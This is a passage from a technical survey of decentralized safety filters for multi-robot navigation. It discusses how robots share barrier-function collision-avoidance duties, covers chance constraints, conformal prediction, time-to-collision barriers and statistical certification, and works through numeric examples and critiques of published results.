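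Velocity-based methods are quick to compute, but their guarantees concern velocities over a limited time, as *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt's safety barrier certificates (2016, 2017) divide barrier constraints between robots instead. Each robot runs its own optimising filter, which enforces its share of the constraint with every neighbour. With 30 robots, each filter handles 29 neighbours, while a central computer would have to handle all 435 pairs at once.

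### Shares that match each robot's abilities

Equal shares can ask too much of a clumsy robot. Real robots control their acceleration, and the barrier constraint then demands a combined acceleration away from each other:

s₁ + s₂ ≥ D

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two robots' accelerations away from each other. The demand D is positive when they are approaching too fast for their distance. Suppose D is 4 m/s², and robot 1 can provide up to 5 m/s² but robot 2 only up to 1 m/s². Equal shares require 2 m/s² from each, so robot 2 has no acceptable action. Any split that gives robot 1 between 75% and 100% of the demand would work.

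Kim and colleagues compute this range for every pair. They start from a split that gives more of the duty to the robot that can more easily accelerate back towards its intended motion. If that split lies outside the feasible range, they move it to the nearest end. If the two robots together cannot meet the demand, the method goes back to equal shares.

They tested this with simulated teams of five types of robot, from those that can move in any direction to those that can only drive forwards and steer. The robots had 50 s to reach random goals in an 11 by 11 m area, with 50 runs for each team size. A violation means two robots came closer than the required distance. For most types that distance includes an extra 0.1 or 0.2 m per robot, so not every violation is a collision.

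| Method | Reached goal, 10 robots | Violations per run | Reached goal, 30 robots | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by ability | 97.4% | 0.1 | 89.6% | 5.1 |
| No safety filter | 94.2% | 4.3 | 87.1% | 59.7 |
| Worst-case filter, same planner | 33.4% | 0.0 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Worst-case filter, its original planner | 24.6% | 1.1 | 0.9% | 3.2 |

With the worst-case filter, almost none of the 30 robots arrived. Its lower number of violations is therefore less impressive, because even with the better planner it had nearly five violations per robot that arrived, compared with about 0.2 with sharing. However, Kim and colleagues tested each filter at only one level of caution, and a less cautious setting of the worst-case filter might have done better.

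The robots that shared the duty still had violations because the proof requires every robot's filter to find a solution at every moment. In the 30-robot runs, a robot's filter found no solution in 1.92% of its time steps, and the robot then braked as hard as it could. At 20 steps per second, this happened about 11 times a second across the team. A robot can be caught between two neighbours, like the ego car between the leader and the lorry, and no division of the duty within a single pair prevents this.

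With equal shares, robots had no solution in 3.48% of steps. Most of the improvement was among robots that can only drive forwards, whose rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62%. Kim and colleagues give no arrival rates for equal shares, so we can't tell how much of the difference in the table comes from the choice of shares and how much from sharing the duty at all, which may account for most of it.

### Shares that follow the risk

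Lyu and colleagues base the shares on how much danger each robot is in. They estimate how close each pair is to breaking its barrier constraint, allowing for uncertain motion, and add up these risks over all of a robot's neighbours. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, robot 1 gets

α = R₂/(R₁ + R₂)

A robot at high risk thus gets a small part of the margin. In the two-robot example with h = 2 m, if robot 1 has three times the risk of robot 2 because other robots surround it, it may drive at 0.5 m/s and robot 2 at 1.5 m/s. Lyu and colleagues also add a large constant to each pair's risk to keep it positive, which moves the shares closer to one half. If the risks are 3 and 1 and the constant adds 10 to each, robot 1 gets 46% of the margin instead of 25%.

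In a simulation, six robots swapped places in 402 s, 4.7% less than with equal shares, which must therefore have taken about 420 s. A central controller that chose all six actions together took 617 s, so most of the advantage over it came from dividing the constraint at all. The central controller minimised the total correction at each moment, which does not necessarily minimise the time to finish.

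This rule needs no messages, but every robot has to see the positions and velocities of all the others. If one of two robots misses a neighbour that the other can see, they calculate different risks, and their shares no longer add up to one.

### Giving one robot in each pair the whole duty

Since one cautious robot can protect a pair, a designer can also assign the whole constraint to one of the two. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), robots bid for this duty. A robot's bid is the square of the smallest change to its intended acceleration that would satisfy the constraint. Neighbours exchange bids, and the lower bidder takes the duty, but each robot can have only a limited number of duties.

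To calculate its bid, a robot has to assume how its neighbour will accelerate. Autenrieb and Spiller assume that a neighbour in radio contact will mirror the avoiding manoeuvre, and that any other neighbour will not accelerate.

The mirroring assumption conflicts with the auction, because the auction frees the neighbour from the duty to avoid. Suppose the robots in the two-robot example bid with speeds instead of accelerations, h is 2 m, and robot 1 wants to drive at 2 m/s and robot 2 at 1 m/s. If each expects the other to mirror it, each may drive at up to 1 m/s. Robot 2 needs no correction, so it makes the lower bid and takes on the duty. Robot 1 can then drive at 2 m/s, and their speeds add up to 3 m/s, although the constraint allows only 2 m/s. If this continues, robot 2 makes the lower bid every time and the margin is gone after 0.8 s.

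As a safeguard, Autenrieb and Spiller require each robot to always enforce the constraint against neighbours that are dangerously close. Whether this happens early enough to prevent a collision depends on how hard the robots can brake. In their simulations, groups of 3, 8 and 20 robots stay apart in a 6 by 6 m area, but the paper reports no times or failure rates and does not compare the auction with any other method.

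#### The mixed-integer version

The missing condition appears in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026), whose safety theorem holds only if a robot never underestimates how strongly its neighbour accelerates towards it. To meet this condition in the example, robot 2 would have to know that robot 1 intends to drive at 2 m/s. It would then stand still at h = 2 m. The program of Chen and colleagues also made one vehicle in a pair responsible, but it did not need this condition because the responsible vehicle guarded against anything the other could do.

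In the new method, a central program assigns the duties by minimising the sum of the bids. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each robot in each pair and requires at least one of the two to take the duty. In this simplified form, nothing links one pair to another, so the best assignment gives each duty to the lower bidder, as the auction would without its limit on duties. This does not require a mixed-integer program, but one would become useful if the designer also limited how many duties a robot may have.

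In a simulation with 100 agents, dividing the duty let all of them reach their goals in 7.50 s, compared with 22.60 s when every agent enforced the constraint with all its neighbours. The paths were also smoother, because two agents no longer reacted to the same encounter. However, the simulation ignored limits on acceleration. With real limits, an agent with several duties may be unable to fulfil them all, which the theorem assumes never happens.

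### Anticipating the worst without assigning duties

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, offer an alternative that needs neither bids nor a central program. The agents share their states but not their next actions. Each agent first looks for actions that satisfy the team's barrier condition whatever the others do, and among these it picks the one closest to its intended action. If at least one agent finds such an action, the team meets the condition at that step.

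An agent that cannot protect the team alone stays close to a policy already known to be safe. Lederer and colleagues divide that policy's spare margin equally among the agents, and each may depart from the policy only as far as its share allows. Even if every agent is in this position, their combined departures are still small enough to meet the safety condition.

In the two-robot example, a robot can always protect the pair by retreating. If the robots could not reverse, neither could guard against the other once h fell below 2 m. If the known safe policy is then to stand still, the spare margin lets the two speeds add up to h, so under equal sharing each robot may drive at h/2. Oddly, each robot can barely move when h is just above 2 m but may drive at almost 1 m/s when h is just below it, because each then relies on the other to limit its speed.

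Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on two agents that pull a mass between them with springs. It performed about as well as a central filter, and the agents could guard against the worst case most of the time. In a second test, with agents avoiding one another, violations increased as the team grew from two agents to four. The method suits only small teams, because every agent needs the whole team's state and must search more combinations of actions as the team grows.

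The models are uncertain, so the proof gives only a probability of staying safe. For K steps from a starting value h₀ of the barrier function, that probability is at least

(1 − exp(−β(αh₀ + ε))) × (1 − exp(−βε))^(K − 1)

Here β sets the level of risk aversion, α is the fraction of the barrier value to keep, and ε is an extra margin. In the experiments ε was 0, so the formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step. The low numbers of violations are therefore evidence only of how the filter behaved in those tests.

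### Learning the shares from drivers

Human drivers never agree on a formula, but their behaviour shows how they divide the duty. Remy and colleagues measure it by how far each driver departs from what they would have liked to do. In their model, the drivers behave as if they jointly minimised

γ₁(u₁ − w₁)² + γ₂(u₂ − w₂)²

subject to the barrier constraint, where w₁ and w₂ are the controls they want. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ add up to one, and a smaller weight means more responsibility. If both robots in the example want to drive at 2 m/s and h is 2 m, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 make robot 1 slow down by 1.5 m/s and robot 2 by 0.5 m/s. Remy and colleagues run this calculation backwards. They search for the weights that best reproduce the recorded controls, and let a small neural network choose weights to suit the situation.

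The data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When one car started behind but was faster, the network learned that the slower car usually gave way. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, the network gave each driver half the responsibility in every situation. Sometimes one driver had yielded and sometimes the other, so equal shares were an average that described neither case. A controller that relied on equal shares would assume that the other driver would make half the correction needed to avoid a collision, when that driver might make none.

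The result also depends on what the drivers wanted, which Remy and colleagues had to guess using a hand-designed formula. For example, a driver who slows from 2 to 1 m/s has given way by 1 m/s if they wanted to stay at 2 m/s, but has not given way at all if they wanted to slow to 1 m/s anyway.

In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) deal with the averaging by predicting a probability distribution over the weights. They trained their model on five minutes of drone footage of traffic at one intersection. In one scene, the model at first assigned some probability to an arriving car speeding up and some to it slowing down. As the car got closer, the model assigned a higher probability to it giving way to a car that had arrived earlier.

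Nobody can observe the true weights, so the models were tested on the paths that the weights imply. Over 1 s, the five versions of the responsibility model had an average error of 0.18 to 0.22 m, compared with 0.41 m when every driver was assumed to do as they wanted. A network that predicted the controls directly had an average error of 0.14 m. Its error exceeded 1 m in 1.3% of cases, compared with 9% to 10% for the responsibility models. Two of the versions ended up assigning every driver the same weight, because most cars in the recording were driving at constant speed and showed little sign of giving way.

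These models can help an engineer understand or predict traffic. Because real drivers sometimes break the barrier constraint, the models allow violations at a penalty. A controller that simply adopted the learned weights would therefore have no safety proof.

### When a robot can rely on its neighbours

Sharing is easiest to justify within a fleet that runs the same software, because the designer can check before deployment that every robot calculates the same shares from the same information. Robots from different manufacturers need a common standard or messages that state what each will do. They must also agree on what the number that sets the shares means. A value of 0.8 gives a robot more freedom under Lyu and colleagues' rule, but under Kim and colleagues' rule it means 80% of the braking when two robots approach too fast. If D is 4 m/s² and each robot's convention assigns it only 20%,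 the pair brakes at a combined 1.6 m/s².

Enforceable rules can also justify relying on others, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on the car behind to keep its distance. But the law is mostly enforced after a collision, and many people in a crowd owe the robot no particular duty. The cafeteria robot did better when its plans assumed that people would make room, yet people in the tower-building study often did not. When a robot moves among people, an engineer can use learned shares of the avoidance duty to plan its path and still design the safety filter to rely on less cooperation.

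A robot that loses radio contact can switch to worst-case assumptions without telling the other robot, because one cautious robot is enough to protect both, but it has to switch early enough. Suppose robot 1 takes half the constraint at h = 3 m while robot 2 keeps coming at 2 m/s. If robot 1 can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² in either direction, it has to start braking and backing away within 0.8 s, by which time h has fallen to about 0.7 m. If it can manage only 2 m/s², 3 m is already too close. Once it is too late to switch, the robot is safe only if its neighbour cooperates.

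Engineers can find misjudged shares by logging how much of the constraint each neighbour uses. At h = 3 m, a neighbour with a half share may approach at 1.5 m/s, so one that approaches at 2 m/s has exceeded its share well before any collision. Frequent steps without a solution suggest that some robots have a larger share than they can fulfil. If robots repeatedly swerve apart and turn back, both are probably making the whole correction.

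#### Deadlock

Robots can also follow their shares perfectly and get stuck. If the two robots in the example want to get past each other, equal shares bring them to a halt face to face at h = 0. The constraint would allow one to back up while the other advances at the same speed, but shares of h give neither of them any reason to do so. The designer can add an agreed priority c:

u₁ ≤ h/2 − c and u₂ ≤ h/2 + c

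The two limits still add up to h. With c = 1 m/s, robot 1 backs up at 1 m/s when h = 0 and robot 2 follows it until they reach a place to pass. But if both robots act as if they have priority, each advances at 1 m/s and they collide.

In open space, a common rule such as keeping to the right can break the symmetry. Lyu and colleagues used one in their six-robot test, and the robots began to circle one another. When the robots shared the duty to avoid collisions equally, two caught in the middle tried to break out and got in the others' way. When the shares were based on risk, these two had so little freedom that they stopped and waited, and the group finished sooner. Kim and colleagues leave deadlock to future work. In their largest teams, about three of the 30 robots had not reached their goals when time ran out.

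## Accepting a stated probability of failure and verifying it

Each conditional guarantee so far assumes that some behaviour never occurs, such as a leader braking harder than 6 m/s² or a robot failing to do its share of collision avoidance. None of them gives the frequency of collisions if that behaviour occurs anyway. The engineer can instead state how often the system may fail, then show that it fails no more often than that. This requires probabilities, which worst-case analysis was meant to avoid, so the result depends heavily on where the engineer gets them.

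### Chance constraints and risk budgets

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the planning problem as

minimise J subject to P(H ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

Here J is a quantity to minimize, such as travel time, H is above zero if the agents come too close at any moment of the encounter, and α is the accepted probability of failure.

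Suppose the planner's errors in predicting one pedestrian's position at one moment, measured in the direction of the car, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An error exceeds 3.1 standard deviations toward the car 0.1% of the time, so a margin of about 1.55 m is enough for α = 0.1%.

Five pedestrians over 50 time steps give 250 opportunities for a collision. Planners usually handle this with Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the planner divides the 0.1% equally, each opportunity gets 0.0004%, and the margin grows to about 4.5 standard deviations, or 2.2 m.

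Whether this is too cautious depends on how the errors are related. If all 250 are independent, the sum is almost exact. But someone who is 2 m off the predicted path at one step will still be about 2 m off it a tenth of a second later. If each pedestrian's error stayed the same for all 50 steps, the true risk would be only 0.002%, and 3.5 standard deviations would have been enough. A chance constraint can therefore also be too cautious, even though it doesn't assume that pedestrians are hostile.

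Dividing the budget unequally recovers some of the loss. If the car comes near a pedestrian in only 10 of the 250 cases, the planner can give each of those 10 almost 0.01%, which reduces their margin to 3.7 standard deviations. The other 240 cases need hardly any of the budget because the pedestrians are far away.

Dividing the failure budget differently does not help if the assumed error distribution is wrong. A logistic distribution with the same standard deviation looks much like a normal one in everyday data, but it makes an error beyond the margin of 4.5 standard deviations about 75 times as likely. The probabilities for all 250 opportunities would then add up to 7.6% instead of 0.1%.

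### Conformal prediction of other agents' paths

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed curve with recorded errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to pedestrians. The engineer trains a predictor on one set of recordings, runs it on a second set, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With K recordings in the second set and an accepted miss rate δ, the planner draws a region around each new prediction whose radius is the p-th smallest error:

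p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 recordings and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the next pedestrian behaves like the recorded ones, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. This works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, and a poor predictor only makes the region larger.

If p is larger than K, no recorded error is large enough and the radius is infinite. Small risk budgets therefore need many recordings, and the number depends on how the engineer groups the errors. For the budget of 0.1% over five agents and 50 steps:

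| Error the engineer sorts | Accepted miss rate for each | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent at each step | 0.0004% | 249,999 |
| The largest over all agents at each step | 0.002% | 49,999 |
| The largest over all agents and steps | 0.1% | 999 |

Sorting encounters by their largest error avoids dividing the failure budget, but it makes the region one step ahead as wide as the region 50 steps ahead.

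These probabilities are also averages over possible sets of recordings, so they may not hold for a particular set. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by using a stricter miss rate. To be 95% confident of covering at least 90% of paths with 1,000 recordings, they use the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th.

#### Results with pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues first simulated a robot among three pedestrians. They used 2,000 calibration recordings and divided a budget of 5% equally over 20 steps, so the radius at each step was the fifth-largest error. In 498 of 500 test recordings (99.6%), every pedestrian stayed inside the regions for all 20 steps. The budget required only 95%, and the researchers say that dividing it using Boole's inequality may have contributed to the extra caution.

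Replanning at every step reduced the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367. The proof still holds, because only the regions one step ahead then have to be correct. But it also assumes that the planner finds an acceptable path at every step, which it may not do in a dense crowd.

In a driving simulator, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and came closer to them than the required distance in 1 of 100 runs. The theorem does not strictly apply to these runs, because the experiment used the smallest of several calculated radii, let the planner violate the distance constraint when it found no solution, and divided the 5% allowed probability of failure over 30 steps although the drive lasted 60. By Boole's inequality, the allowed probability for the whole drive was then 10%.

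The method also requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded encounters and the new one is equally likely. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that the robot's movements do not change how pedestrians walk. They expect this to be roughly true if a car drives cautiously. The assumption is less plausible if the car uses smaller regions to drive more boldly.

### When people react to the robot

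Exchangeability fails when people respond to a change in the robot's driving. For instance, recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car do not show what those people would do if the car accelerated.

The resulting error can be in either direction. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) showed this in simulations where vehicles had to reach their goals within 30 s. It compared a planner calibrated once with two that repeatedly drove with the current regions, recorded what the other vehicles did, recalculated the radius, and adjusted the radius most of the way towards the new value. One of these two also retrained its predictor in every cycle. All three planners used the same total number of recordings. A miss means that another vehicle was outside its predicted region.

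| Calibration | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The single calibration made the prediction regions far too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. It made the regions far too small with three vehicles, all of which now used them.

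Binny and Dixit prove that the cycle settles if a change in the radius produces a smaller change in the next calculated radius. For example, if adding 1 m to the radius alters people's behavior enough to change the next calculation by 0.5 m, the corrections keep shrinking, but if the calculation changes by 1.2 m, they may grow. The guarantee applies only once the radius has settled, and it may not stay settled. With three vehicles and no retraining, the regions began to change again when the researchers continued the cycle.

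Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee during every cycle, so they add an allowance for people's reactions before the car changes its driving. Let r be the present radius, q the radius that the latest recordings call for, and κ the most that people's paths can shift for each metre of change in r. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 m. The radius has changed by 0.8 m, so people's paths can shift by at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 m in response. The new radius covers this shift because it equals q plus 0.4 m.

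The test used a simulated pedestrian who moves away from the car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. The regions were supposed to contain 90% of paths. Calibrating only once gave a radius of 0.54 m and regions that contained almost none of the paths. Recalibrating without the allowance failed in the same way at first and recovered later. With the allowance, the radius settled at 0.78 m, and the regions met the target throughout. The proof of safety no longer applies to a path outside its region, although such a path does not necessarily lead to a collision, especially when the pedestrian is moving away.

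The allowance reintroduces an assumption about behaviour, because someone has to justify κ. A pedestrian who keeps walking when the car drives at 20 km/h but jumps back at 21 km/h violates any such limit. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ below 1/3, but a second test, with drones, used 0.6. In that test, the radius still shrank from 8 m to about 1 m without a collision, but the methods without the allowance had no collisions either, because the other drones had learned to avoid everyone.

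A hostile agent can defeat all these methods by behaving normally until calibration ends. They suit settings where people react to the robot but do not try to exploit it.

### A barrier based on time to collision

The engineer can also build the accepted probability into a control barrier function. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, do this for vehicles subject to random disturbances. They define τ as the time a pursuer would need to hit the ego agent if it used its full speed and acceleration and the ego agent did nothing. Their barrier function is

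B = exp(τ_c − τ)

where τ_c is a critical time, long enough for an evasive manoeuvre. B reaches 1 when τ falls to τ_c. If τ_c is 5 s and the pursuer needs 8 s, B is 0.05.

The filter keeps the expected rate of change of B at or below −αB + β, where α and β are settings. If it always manages this and α is at least β, the probability that B reaches 1 within T seconds is at most

1 − (1 − B₀) × exp(−βT)

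where B₀ is the value at the start. With B₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.018 per second, this gives 25% for 10 s and 69% for a minute, so the guarantee soon becomes weak. With several agents, the probabilities for all pairs have to be added up, again by Boole's inequality, and five agents already form ten pairs.

Barthel Sorensen and colleagues tested the filter in 1,000 simulated crossings with a second agent that kept a constant velocity. The guarantee required 75% of the runs to be safe, and 91.8% were safe. The ego agent reached its goal in 63% of the runs. With a filter that used a different barrier, 97.6% of runs were safe, but the agent reached its goal in only 6%. With another filter, only 62.4% of runs were safe, less than the supposed guarantee, because the filter could not always satisfy its constraint.

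The same problem affected the new filter in a harder test, where five pursuers chased an aircraft at up to 1.5 times its top speed. The aircraft had 3.7 collisions per 100 s with the new filter, compared with 16.2 with a filter based on distance. But it violated the constraint almost all the time, so the bound did not apply. The bound also does not include the errors of the neural network that estimated τ.

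To reduce the risk further, the researchers add a backup policy that takes over when τ falls to τ_c. If it succeeds with probability p, they multiply the collision bound by 1 − p, so a backup that works 90% of the time would reduce 25% to 2.5%. This is correct only if each pair needs the backup at most once. A backup that takes over three times, with a 10% chance of failing each time, has a 27% chance of failing at least once. The researchers also assume that avoiding one neighbour never endangers another, which is false for the ego car between the leader and the lorry.

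### Testing a finished system

The methods above calculate a probability from a model or from recorded paths. An engineer can also treat the whole system as a black box, run it many times and count the failures. This works for learned filters too.

Hu uses a condition from earlier work on testing learned filters. Run N independent trials and count k failures. Choose a confidence parameter β, the accepted probability of certifying too low a failure rate, and find the smallest ε that satisfies

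sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N trials fail. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. If that probability is tiny, a system with that failure rate would almost certainly have failed more often, so the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that the true rate is no higher than ε.

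If no trial fails, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For 20,000 trials and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.058%, so the trials certify a safety level of 99.94%. The 1,000 failure-free trials of the belief-space policy on a grid would certify only 98.9% at the same confidence. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about 11.5 million trials without a failure.

Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra trials. Reducing β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ requires only 20% more failure-free trials. The added confidence is useful because engineers often test several versions and pick the best, which makes it more likely that a bad version passes by luck. With ten versions, using β = 10⁻⁶ for each keeps the overall β at 10⁻⁵. However, the calculation is invalid if engineers repair a filter after each failure and rerun the same trials, because the filter has then been fitted to those trials.

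### Certifying the belief-space filter

Hu applied this test to the learned belief-space filter, which narrows its assumptions as it observes the other agent. Each of the 20,000 trials lasted up to 10 s and started from a state that the filter gave a safety value of at least 0.1. The filter failed in 438 trials, or 2.2%, which certifies a safety probability of at least 97.34% at β = 10⁻⁵.

Raising the minimum safety value for using the filter to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7%, but it excluded many states where the filter works well. Most failures happened when the filter's inferred limits were wrong, so Hu instead tried to exclude the states that lead to wrong limits.

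Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict, from the starting state, whether the other agent will at some point act outside the inferred limits. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%. Hu then ran 20,000 new trials from accepted states only. The filter failed in 107, which certifies a success rate of at least 99.21%.

The inferred limits were still wrong in 101 of these 107 failures, so the classifier missed some cases it was meant to catch. But it also removed most of the failures in which the limits had been right throughout, which fell from 100 in the first test to six in the second. The rejected states were apparently difficult for other reasons as well.

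A fair comparison of the two approaches holds the certified safety level fixed and counts how many encounters each one rejects. With the classifier, the overall rejection rate was about as low as the classifier's own. Reaching the same safety level by raising the threshold alone led to a much higher rejection rate.

#### Rejected encounters

Hu gives two options for a rejected encounter. The system can hand control to a human driver, or it can switch to a more conservative filter that has its own certificate for that state. Either option has to work in the encounters that the classifier flags as difficult. If the classifier also rejects 4.67% of the starting states in the first test, about 36% of those rejected states ended in failure.

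The second option also needs a filter that is actually safer. The learned robust filter, for example, failed in 22.3% of encounters with a hostile person who obeyed the inference hypothesis. If a fallback failed that often in the rejected cases, the failure rate over all encounters would be about 1.6%, roughly three times the 0.5% observed in the accepted cases. An engineer should report this combined rate alongside the certified rate.

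### Limits of the certificate

The 99.21% figure holds for one opponent policy. Hu trained that opponent to cause failures and expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than it does. But the training only approximates the worst opponent, so a more effective one could raise the failure rate without contradicting the certificate.

The certificate also holds only for the distribution of starting states used in testing. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van in 1% of the tested states, and the filter fails in half of those. These failures add 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, which fits within the certified limit of 0.79%. If the same situation makes up 20% of encounters on a delivery route, the filter fails in at least 10% of all encounters on that route.

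Finally, the trials are only as realistic as the simulator. The inaccurate steering model in Leung and colleagues' controller would have made a simulation inaccurate too. Each trial also covers only 10 s. Hu suggests rechecking the current state during longer encounters, but each new period adds risk, and the states halfway through an encounter may differ from the tested starting states.

### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

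Since people may behave differently on the road than in the tests, the engineer has to keep checking the assumptions after deployment. This starts with logging the number of encounters, every action outside the assumed set, and whether the ego agent was in an exposed state when that action occurred. Suppose the design allows for one leader in 10,000 braking harder than assumed, and the fleet meets five such leaders in its first 10,000 encounters. If the design figure were right, five or more would occur only 0.4% of the time, so the engineer should widen the assumed set without waiting for a collision.

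A robot can also adjust its prediction regions as it operates by using adaptive conformal prediction, which enlarges them after misses and shrinks them after successes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such regions to construct a safety filter during operation. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind may hold only on average over time. With a 10% miss rate, all the misses in an hour could fall within six minutes spent in a crowd.

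Logs contain few deliberate attacks, so the engineer also needs opponents trained to break the assumption. For a belief-space filter, the training can reward the opponent for making the filter drop a type and then acting like that type. The engineer should retrain the opponent whenever the filter changes, because an opponent trained against the old version may miss the new one's weaknesses.

#### When to switch

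When an assumption about another agent begins to look wrong, the ego agent should switch to assuming a wider set of actions for that agent. The switch keeps the safety guarantee only if the safety value function for the wider set is still at or above zero at that moment. A car driving at 10 m/s towards someone at the kerb 40 m ahead can stop in time until it is about 15 m away, even if that person is a Segway rider. It can therefore watch for 2.5 s and switch at any point without losing the guarantee. After that, its safety depends on having judged the person correctly.

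An ego agent that always keeps this option open never enters an exposed state, so it in effect always obeys the wider guarantee. It can plan more smoothly, but to follow more closely it has to enter exposed states, where monitoring can shorten the time in danger but not rule the danger out.

In that case it helps to set the alarm below the assumed limit. At 20 m/s, a follower that guards against braking at up to 7 m/s² needs a gap of 14.8 m. If the alarm goes off only above 7 m/s², there may be no warning before a collision. If it goes off at 6 m/s², a leader that brakes at 6.5 m/s² triggers it while the guarantee still holds. Once both cars are back at 20 m/s, the follower can prepare for braking at 8 m/s². This requires a gap of 18.3 m at 20 m/s but only 14.6 m at 19 m/s, so the follower already has enough room once it has slowed gently to 19 m/s, which takes less than 2 s. It can then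 open the gap at the lower speed.

The ego agent also needs a rule for switching back. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues start their backup policy when the time to collision falls to τ_c but end it only when that time rises to twice τ_c. With a single threshold, an ego agent near it would keep switching between the two sets. A follower can similarly keep the wider set until the leader has driven for several minutes without braking hard, or for the rest of the journey if the longer gap reduces performance only slightly.
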